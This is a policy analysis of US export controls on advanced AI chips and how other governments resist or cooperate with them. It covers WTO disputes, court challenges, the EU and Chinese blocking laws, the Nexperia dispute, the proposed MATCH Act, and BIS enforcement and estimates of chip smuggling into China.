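The United States has long maintained that each state alone decides whether the WTO's national security exception applies. WTO panels rejected this view in cases about US metal tariffs and origin-marking rules, according to IELP Blog's *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024). On December 12, 2022, China requested WTO consultations, the first stage of a dispute, over the American chip controls. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists advanced chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment among the subjects of the dispute. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, USTR repeated that the WTO cannot review questions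 of national security.

In March 2026, the United States asked other WTO members to adopt its view of the security exceptions as the official interpretation (*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, 2026). Each state would decide whether it faced an emergency and whether its action was necessary. A panel would only "note the invocation", as quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). This would protect American chip controls from review, but China could use the same interpretation to defend its rare-earth controls.

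### Challenges in US courts

Companies cannot sue the US government for breaking WTO rules, because the US law implementing those rules does not allow it. They have to argue instead that BIS exceeded its powers under American law.

Teter bases such an argument on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the government control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Teter reads as jurisdiction that already exists. It also states that controls the United States imposes alone should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, and that the government should consider the effect on American technological leadership.

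Courts also presume that Congress does not intend to violate international law. Under the *Charming Betsy* canon, named after an 1804 Supreme Court case, a court should choose the reading that respects that law when a statute has two reasonable readings. Teter concludes that BIS has no power to issue an FDPR without a good-faith security reason. A separate presumption, that American statutes apply only within the United States, does not limit BIS here, because the act expressly covers foreigners.

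Congress can override international law if it does so clearly, and the government has a good argument that it did so here. The act mentions foreign policy alongside national security. Since foreign policy alone does not satisfy the protective principle, a court could conclude that Congress wanted to give BIS more freedom than international law allows.

Most companies would have trouble getting a court to consider these arguments, because the act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. They can still claim that BIS acted "ultra vires", or beyond its powers, but they must show that it plainly broke a clear and mandatory prohibition. A federal appeals court has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football.

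Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, went to court after BIS put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) summarizes the appeals court's decision not to suspend the listing. Teter thinks the court read the Export Control Reform Act too broadly, but also that a challenge to controls used for economic bargaining would differ from Esquel's case, which involved human rights, one of the act's stated purposes.

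Teter expects other constitutional claims to do little better. A company could argue that Congress gave BIS too much power without guidance, but courts rarely strike down a law on that ground. It could also seek compensation for lost business, but winning would leave the rule in place.

Courts are more willing to intervene when Congress lets them examine the evidence. On August 7, 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the Defense Department from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, as a "Chinese military company". The judge found that all three of the department's reasons were factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The department's list of Chinese military companies is separate from the Entity List, and its designations are subject to ordinary judicial review.

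Yangtze Memory, the Chinese chipmaker, has sued for the documents behind its Entity List designation. In October 2025, a judge ruled that BIS had not adequately justified withholding them (WorldECR, *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents*, 2025). In another suit, the company alleges that BIS relied on false information from a competitor (Export Compliance Daily, *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says*, 2025). Winning the suit for documents would not remove the company from the list, but the documents might help it persuade BIS to do so.

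Moloney (2025) agrees that Entity List decisions often lack transparency and get little judicial review, but worries that courts' growing unwillingness to defer to agencies could make it harder for BIS to rely on broad terms such as "national security". Teter expects judges to remain sympathetic to the government on security matters.

A company that BIS has fined has a better route, because courts can review civil penalties and export bans. It could argue that the FDPR never lawfully covered its goods. But it would have to refuse a settlement, which Seagate and Bosch both accepted, and risk losing American supplies while the case continued.

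### What a state can do without a court

Foreign governments have even fewer legal options than companies. They cannot sue the United States in its own courts without its consent. The International Court of Justice also needs American consent to hear a case against the United States, which withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there.

The United States cannot refuse to take part in a WTO case, but it can prevent a ruling from taking effect. Any state that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, where the appeal is never decided because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. The United States did this in early 2026, after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports that China criticized the United States for appealing to a body that does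 not function.

An affected state can still protest, which has legal value because customary law depends partly on what states accept. Voetelink warned in 2023 that other countries' silence about the newer versions of the FDPR could look like consent. A formal objection takes little effort to write, but a government that wants more American chips may prefer not to send one.

A country that objects to the controls can also negotiate an exemption. The United States exempted countries with similar controls from the versions of its foreign direct product rule that target Russia and Belarus, probably to avoid a repeat of the 1982 pipeline dispute. The legal objection still stands for countries without an exemption, but influential allies have less reason to raise it.

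States can also retaliate with their own controls. Teter warns that if many countries copied the FDPR, a single product could need permission from several governments. Foreign companies might also avoid American technology, which would gradually make the FDPR less powerful.

A state can forbid its companies from obeying the American rules, or refuse to help the United States enforce them. A factory that already has its American machines and owns nothing in the United States could then ignore an American fine, as long as it could manage without American spare parts.

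## When do host countries resist, and when do they cooperate?

When a foreign government gives orders to companies in a host country, the host can forbid them to obey, protest but let them obey, or adopt a similar rule of its own. Since 1982, governments have objected most strongly when a US order required local companies to give up business that local law allowed. They have rarely gone beyond protest unless they could manage without American supplies or could withhold something the United States needed.

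### The 1982 pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s, Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped US exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European factories could still make much of what the pipeline needed. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license.

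The order applied even to contracts that companies had already signed. John Brown, a British engineering company, built turbines using designs and parts from General Electric. It had no American parent, but the order forbade it to deliver the turbines.

European governments responded with orders of their own. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid John Brown and three other companies from complying with the US ban. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had built for the pipeline. West Germany and Italy told their companies to honor their contracts. When the companies shipped, the United States cut them off from American oil and gas equipment and technology, and in some cases from all American goods.

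A Dutch court ruled on a related order that September. Sensor Nederland, an American company's subsidiary in the Netherlands, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused, citing the US ban. The District Court in The Hague held that Sensor was a Dutch company because it was organized under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands, so its nationality did not justify the US order. The court found no other basis for the order in international law and told Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty.

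Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied being part of any such agreement. The pipeline was finished, and the United States had gained little from extending the sanctions.

The European governments were in a strong position because they agreed with each other, the contracts were worth a lot during a recession, and Washington needed several of them to accept new American missiles the following year. A country that wants AI chips today usually has less to bargain with.

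### How blocking statutes work

A blocking statute gives a company a legal duty to ignore certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted its version in 1996, mainly in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. It works in four ways:

- A European company must tell the European Commission within 30 days if one of the listed foreign laws affects its interests.
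- It may not comply with a listed law unless the Commission authorizes it to.
- European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws.
- A company can sue to recover losses that someone caused by applying those laws.

The EU statute covers only the laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran. The annex does not include the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control AI chips. A Dutch data center that turns away a Chinese customer because of the remote access rule therefore does not break the statute.

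Even when a blocking statute applies, many companies obey the foreign law. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018, despite the EU's updated blocking statute. Total said American banks were involved in more than 90% of its financing. Losing access to those banks was a bigger threat to the company than a European fine.

In a German case, Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with Bank Melli Iran, which was under US sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In December 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU blocking statute could make such a termination invalid, but that a national court also had to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. A company with a large American business therefore has a better chance of being allowed to end such a contract than one that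 does little business there.

It is also hard to prove that a company acted because of a foreign law. A bank that closes an Iranian customer's account can say the account was unprofitable. A blocking statute is therefore more useful as a diplomatic protest than as a way to change what companies do, although it can help a customer who has written evidence of the company's reason.

If a host state forbade an AI data center operator to obey US chip controls, the operator could face a fine from the host state for obeying them or lose its supply of new chips for violating them. US authorities would not accept the host state's order as a defense.

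### China's laws against foreign jurisdiction

On January 9, 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules against foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. If the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) keeps a Korean factory from selling chips to a company in Shenzhen, for example, the Shenzhen company has 30 days to report this to the ministry. If officials decide the US rule is unjustified, the ministry can order companies not to comply with it.

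The ministry can penalize Chinese companies that disobey such an order. The Shenzhen company could also sue a business that harmed it by following the US rule. Winning a lawsuit against the Korean factory would be worth most if the factory had assets in China.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China adopted that June, goes further. It forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by foreign states against Chinese people or organizations. Victims can sue in Chinese courts without waiting for the ministry to issue an order. Officials can also freeze the assets of people involved in such measures, refuse them visas and stop Chinese companies from dealing with them.

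China invoked this law in May 2025, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies about Huawei's Ascend processors. The Commerce Ministry said that anyone who carried out the American measures could be breaking the law. Suppose the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker cancels an order for Ascend processors and cites the BIS warning. Keeping the order might have violated US law, but canceling it gives Huawei grounds to sue the subsidiary in China.

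The subsidiary could reduce both risks by choosing another chip for ordinary technical reasons before signing a contract. China's law, like the EU's, encourages companies to keep quiet about why they refused a deal.

China added broader regulations on April 7, 2026. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that the regulations let China take countermeasures when a foreign state's extraterritorial measures violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. China decides for itself whether those conditions are met, so officials have broad discretion over when to use countermeasures.

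In *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (2026), Suri, an analyst at the American policy consultancy Capstone, suggests that China could use the April regulations against countries that adopt US chip controls under pressure. A company in a third country could then face penalties from one government for making a sale and from the other for refusing it.

China at first responded more mildly to the remote access rule. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "economic coercion" and said China would do what was necessary to protect its interests, but announced no specific countermeasure.

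### How the United States and China suspended their rules

China had more success when it threatened to restrict supplies. BIS published the Affiliates Rule, with its 50% ownership test, on September 30, 2025. Nine days later, China announced its rare-earth rules, which covered some products made outside China. President Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. China suspended its new rare-earth rules on November 7, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule three days later. Both suspensions now run until January 10, 2027. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is the MATCH Act?*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary mentioned an extension on September 23, 2026, and that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed it five days later. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*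 (2026) reports that BIS extended its suspension only in November, shortly before it ran out.

The exchange is good evidence that a government can get a US export rule suspended if it controls something American companies need. Carmakers and arms manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths. China's legal objections to earlier US rules had not led to a suspension.

But China did not get the United States to drop its main AI chip controls. The headquarters test stayed in force, and BIS extended it to renting in November 2026, during the truce. The United States seems to have been willing to give up a six-week-old rule, but not the controls it considered most important.

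### Nexperia and the car industry

The Affiliates Rule also affected Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024. Because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, the rule would have put Nexperia under the same restrictions.

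According to Dutch court documents, American officials had warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. The dispute then developed quickly:

- **September 30, 2025:** The Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power to block Nexperia's major decisions. He said there were serious problems with how the company was run and that Europe could lose important technology.
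- **October 1:** A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang. It later put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent management.
- **October 4:** China barred Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips.
- **Late October:** Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to its factory in the Chinese city of Dongguan.
- **November:** After the truce between Trump and Xi, China began allowing exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19.

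China's export ban had a large effect because Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging and testing. Honda halted production at a Mexican plant and cut output in the United States and Canada. Other carmakers and their suppliers searched for replacement chips, which they had to test before installing.

The dispute continued after the minister's decision because the court's measures were separate. In February 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. The Dutch and Chinese parts of the company were still in conflict, with the Dutch side withholding wafers and the Chinese side looking for its own suppliers.

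The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure. The court documents show that the government knew what Washington wanted, but they also describe concerns, unrelated to US rules, about Zhang's management. It is therefore unclear how much the Affiliates Rule affected the decision.

Both the United States and China could disrupt the business of Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands. The United States could restrict its supplies because of who owned it, and China could stop exports from the factories that finished most of its chips. The Dutch government had legal authority over the headquarters in Nijmegen, but it could not make the factory in Dongguan, China, ship chips.

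### Protests against the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split EU member states into two groups. Ten were among the 18 close partners that could buy AI chips almost freely, while the other 17 member states, including Poland, faced limits. The day the United States announced the rule, the European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

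Polish ministers objected that their country was a loyal ally and did not belong in the restricted group. The European Commission also had a practical reason to object. Goods normally move freely within the EU, so a limit that applied in Poland but not in Germany would have encouraged companies to build their data centers in Germany instead.

No EU government told its companies to defy the rule. The United States had few supplies to cut off in the turbine dispute because Europeans could build turbines themselves, but it controlled almost every advanced AI chip that Poland wanted to buy.

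Foreign governments' protests may have contributed to BIS's decision to abandon the rule in May 2025. Their effect is hard to isolate because Nvidia and other American companies also opposed the rule, and a new administration had taken office.

### Malaysia's permits and Singapore's prosecutions

Malaysia and Singapore dealt with smuggling partly through their own laws. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipment. The requirement is based on a Malaysian statute, so Malaysian customs officers can enforce it without accepting that US law applies in their ports.

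Singapore took a similar position without copying the US controls. Its ministers said in February 2025 that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use their ties to Singapore to evade them. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers, which is a crime under Singapore law wherever the servers end up.

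This approach lets the host keep control over investigations on its territory, and it gives the United States help that its own officials could not lawfully compel. But the help is limited, because a fraud charge would probably fail if a company in Singapore told its supplier the truth and still broke a US rule.

Malaysia also considered a rival supplier. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend processors. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, after it attracted attention in Washington, and the trade ministry said the project was private. Malaysia's data centers already depended heavily on American chips, and Huawei had few processors to spare for export.

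### Reactions to the remote access rule

The remote access rule of November 2026 set a license requirement for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, but it normally exempts American-owned data centers. That exemption gave Southeast Asian governments more reason to complain, yet they responded cautiously in the first days.

Ang reports that Singapore was discussing the details with US officials and asking local companies how the rule would affect them. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and consulting its data center industry. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was "prepared" and did not want to become a transshipment hub for China. She promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centers.

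Three days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia began checking its customs records to find out whether anyone had reexported AI chips from the country and, if so, whether the exports had been legal. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials had already raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. They found server racks without the chips that should have been inside. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

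Brazil's position is less clear. A law from April 2025 allows it to retaliate against foreign trade measures, including by suspending intellectual property rights. But it also wants foreign companies to build data centers, and a dispute about chips would make that harder.

The United States did not rely on goodwill alone. In the rule, BIS said that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several responses:

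- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign people and companies involved

Malaysia and Thailand sell electronics and many other goods to the United States, so the threat of import restrictions in a dispute about a few data centers extends to companies that have never bought an advanced chip. A lower export control status could also make it harder for local companies to get other American technology.

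BIS will consider these measures but won't impose them automatically. It may also be hard to tell whether a government is tolerating evasion or is unable to stop it. A country with few customs inspectors could lose track of many chips even if its government wanted to cooperate.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a more forceful approach toward US allies that make chipmaking machines. China cannot yet make the best of these machines, and the United States does not make all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It is already barred from selling those to China, but it can sell and service some older models there.

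American officials have long complained about this difference. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other countries should not undermine US controls by "backfilling", or selling what American companies could not. He threatened to act unilaterally if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not follow Washington, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2025).

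The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would turn this threat into a deadline. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) has several steps:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, US officials would identify the most important chipmaking tools and the Chinese factories that should not receive them. The bill also covers factories in other countries of concern, such as Russia.
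2. They would start negotiating at once to get allies that make such tools to adopt equivalent controls.
3. After 240 days, they would have to certify that all these allies had done so or give Congress a list of those that had not.
4. The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to the important tools exported from the listed countries.

The department could delay the deadline once, by up to 60 days. It could lift the US controls for a country that later adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if that country weakened its rules.

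The bill uses the FDPR and a de minimis threshold of zero to reach foreign machines, so a single controlled American part could bring a Dutch machine under US control. The department could also remove BIS's 2024 exemption for chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Suri notes that BIS granted the exemption because those countries could impose such controls themselves.

The bill would also require licenses for servicing machines at the listed factories. This could have a faster effect than a ban on sales, because lithography machines need frequent maintenance. China could keep using the machines it had already bought, but they would probably become less reliable.

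Congress had not passed the bill as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 36 to 8 on April 22. Hamamoto found that neither the full House nor the Senate committee had acted on it by October 3. The Senate's version still gave allies 150 days instead of 240. Supporters also tried to attach the bill to the Senate's annual defense bill, which failed a procedural vote in July. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, members will have to reintroduce it.

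### How the Netherlands and Japan responded

The Dutch government began objecting to the bill soon after it appeared. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in written answers that the Netherlands had raised objections with Congress and the US government, "particularly regarding the extraterritorial aspects", according to the South China Morning Post. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes the Dutch foreign ministry as calling such measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a technology summit on December 2.

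The EU supported the Dutch position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on November 30 that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as People's Daily Online reports.

Stanciuc puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at nearly a third, and Suri estimates that the bill could cost the company up to $8 billion in Chinese sales. ASML could avoid the controls only by removing American technology from its machines, which would be extremely difficult. Its finance chief has also argued that the restrictions would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. That concern is reasonable, but ASML has a commercial reason to raise it whether or not it is correct.

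The Netherlands does not oppose the aim of the US controls. It introduced its own license requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment in September 2023 and has expanded it twice since. The South China Morning Post reports that one expansion covered two ASML models that the United States had already restricted unilaterally. This brought Dutch rules into line with American ones and moved the licensing decision to the Dutch government. China said it was "dissatisfied".

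On a visit to Washington in June 2026, Sjoerdsma warned against "cooperation by force" but also signed the declaration that made the Netherlands a member of Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates AI supply chains, according to Sterling and Alper in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. In late September, Jetten said he was confident of reaching a workable agreement with Washington.

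Japan has also preferred to present its controls as its own decision. In 2023, after months of American lobbying, it announced license requirements for a wide range of chipmaking equipment. Its trade minister said the move was not coordinated with the United States and did not target any one country. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that about ten Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron, would need licenses. Japan expanded its list again in May 2025.

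Japan appears to have objected to the MATCH Act less openly than the Netherlands. It has reason to be careful with both the United States and China. Fortune (2024) reported that China threatened to retaliate when Japan was considering tighter controls in 2024. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Japan and the Netherlands as taking steps against Chinese chip factories, often discreetly, while trying to limit retaliation from Beijing. A US law that publicly forced them to act would make it much harder for them to be discreet.

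### Which conditions explain resistance?

These cases involve different technologies and periods, and there are too few for a statistical test. But they help distinguish what makes a government complain from what makes it order companies to disobey.

| Government and US measure | Dependence on US supplies | Did the measure bind local companies? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, pipeline order | Moderate | Yes | Ordered companies to deliver or not to comply |
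| Poland, AI Diffusion Rule | High | Mainly limited what they could buy | Protested |
| Malaysia, remote access rule | High | Yes | Checked chip exports under its own law |
| Netherlands, MATCH Act | High, for parts in ASML's machines | It would | Protested and negotiated |
| China, Affiliates Rule | High for chips, but it controlled rare earths | Yes | Threatened supplies |

A dispute about sovereignty is more likely when a foreign government gives orders to companies on the host's soil, because it is forbidding what the host's own law allows. This helps explain the anger in 1982 and the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act. But Malaysia did not order its companies to ignore the remote access rule, even though the rule can stop a Malaysian operator from serving a customer in Malaysia.

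Dependence on American chips best explains why Southeast Asian governments cooperated. Their data centers need new American chips every few years, so defying the United States would have threatened the industry they were trying to protect. Poland and the Netherlands protested despite their own dependence, but neither told its companies to disobey.

Governments also protest more when the harm to local firms is larger. The Dutch government has spent months lobbying for ASML, one of Europe's most valuable companies. A small data center operator in Thailand is unlikely to get the same help. Some Thai operators may gain business if customers leave countries with a worse reputation for smuggling.

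The Netherlands accepted controls that it had negotiated and could administer itself, but objected when Congress proposed to impose controls through the MATCH Act. This suggests that host countries are more likely to cooperate when they are consulted beforehand. However, the Act would also cover more machines and tighten the rules on servicing, so the Dutch might have objected to parts of it even after long negotiations.

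A second source of advanced chips would give host countries an alternative to American suppliers, but Huawei has not yet provided one on a large scale. Malaysia's quick retreat over Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that a government will not risk its American supplies for a small number of Chinese chips. If Chinese companies could export comparable chips in large numbers, the threats in the remote access rule would be less effective.

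China needs foreign AI chips badly but has resisted more than any other country, so dependence on chips alone does not explain its response. It could resist because it had its own leverage as a supplier, and cooperating would not have restored its access to chips, since the US controls were aimed at China.

Japan has mostly cooperated and kept its objections quiet, even though its toolmakers earn a lot in China and Beijing has threatened to retaliate. Its security alliance with the United States probably explains more of this than its need for American chips. But an alliance does not guarantee cooperation, since Britain was also a close ally in 1982 when its government told John Brown to ignore the US order.

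## How well are the rules enforced abroad?

Because BIS cannot search a foreign data center without the host state's help, it relies on sellers' own checks, agreed inspections, penalties at home and the threat of cutting off supplies. These methods have not kept controlled chips out of China. The best recent estimate is that chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s had entered the country in violation of US rules by the end of 2025.

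### How BIS checks a buyer

Sellers make the first check. A chip company knows who placed an order and can ask who will use the chips. But it earns money from the sale, and it learns less when the chips go through a reseller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found in July that enforcement gaps remained despite published warning signs for resellers and distributors.

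BIS can also send someone to look. An "end-use check" is a visit to a foreign buyer, either before the goods leave or after they arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. A specialist picks a risky shipment from shipping records, license records and intelligence reports. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer schedules the visit with the US embassy and the host government. The officer then inspects the site and recommends a rating:

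- **Favorable:** The buyer is using the item as US rules and any license allow.
- **Unfavorable:** There are signs of a violation, such as a different user or location.
- **Unverified:** The officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or the officer could not find the business.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus. BIS rated 38 of them unfavorable and 94 unverified, so officers failed to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. BIS can put an uncooperative buyer on its public Unverified List to warn other sellers, but it still doesn't know where the goods went.

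BIS can learn from a favorable rating that the servers were in the right building on the day of the visit, but not where they will be a month later or who is logging in to them from another country.

### BIS's budget and its officers abroad

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, according to testimony by the agency's head (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). It had 25 enforcement officials overseas. The administration asked Congress to raise these to $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas for fiscal year 2027. The whole agency's budget was $235 million in 2026 and its request for 2027 was $450 million, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

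Other counts of export control officers abroad are lower than Kessler's 25. Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) puts the number at 11 in 2025 and proposes requiring at least 30 at US embassies and consulates. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* says one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Kessler's figure may reflect recent hiring or include other kinds of staff.

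The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from about 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 of the 2025 checks took place before shipment. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks, or nearly three a week each if there were 11 officers.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against about 1.79 million exports there, or roughly one check for every 10,000 exports. The ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods that need no license and BIS tries to check the risky ones.

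The auditors' findings on the shipments selected for checks are more worrying. Of 642 checks that BIS approved over five years, 99 were still open in its system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and BIS had left the other 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese companies on the internal watch list. Managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it was carrying them out.

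AI chips also raise a record-keeping problem that more inspectors would not solve. US export records cover goods that leave the United States, so they normally omit a chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center, even though that chip is subject to the EAR. BIS has to learn about it from the seller, the buyer or another government.

### Fines and the chance of getting caught

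BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, received a $95 million penalty in 2025. In February 2026, BIS reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over equipment that went to a company on the Entity List.

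These companies, like Seagate before them, have their management and much of their property in the United States, so the totals are good evidence that BIS can punish such firms but weak evidence that it can punish a trading company in Southeast Asia with no American assets. BIS's 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 are an even poorer measure of chip enforcement, because they include cases about guns, drugs and stolen cars.

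The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In the testimony *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), BIS enforcement chief Peters calls this too low to deter violations. Its deterrent effect depends heavily on the chance of detection. For example, a dealer who makes a $30 million profit on an illegal $100 million sale would face a maximum fine of $200 million. If BIS catches one such dealer in four, the average fine per sale is at most $50 million, which can exceed the profit. If it catches one in ten, the average is at most $20 million, so the sale is still profitable on average. Violators can also face prison or lose future supplies, but only if BIS identifies them.

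According to the May audit, BIS also generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. Nvidia replaces its leading chips much faster than that.

### How many chips reached China?

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, and the published estimates have very wide ranges. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. This implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS described the data as patchy and probably unreliable. It combined the listings with press reports to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024.

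*Diversion and resale* (April 29, 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, combines two estimates of chip diversion. The first totals the alleged diversions in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts that total down for claims that may be false and up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch compares its result with the CNAS estimate and with the newsletter ChinaTalk's extension of that estimate through 2025.

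| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems.

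Epoch's median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The alleged cases behind the first half of the estimate add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, concerning servers from Super Micro and chips bought by Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of that total, and no court has ruled on either. The much smaller figure for a company called Hao Global, 1,776 chips, rests on a plea deal.

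The estimate depends even more on the detection rate. Epoch assumes that about 25% of diversion is detected, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. Before other adjustments, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if the rate were 80%, and 2.8 million if it were 10%.

Customs data give a partial indication of how well the rules are enforced. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but countries sometimes record the same shipment differently, and not every server contains controlled chips.

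None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies used in other countries. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a critical brief from another Washington think tank, argues that American firms may have sold an unknown number of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries for more than a year. If so, the cause was confusion about the headquarters test after the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule, and extra inspectors would not have fixed that confusion.

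### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest chip-smuggling case ever. Super Micro, an American company, had made the servers, and one defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, senior executive and board member of the company. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that Super Micro was not a defendant.

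The servers in the alleged scheme were worth $2.5 billion in total. According to Epoch, the indictment states that $510 million worth of them reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the total did.

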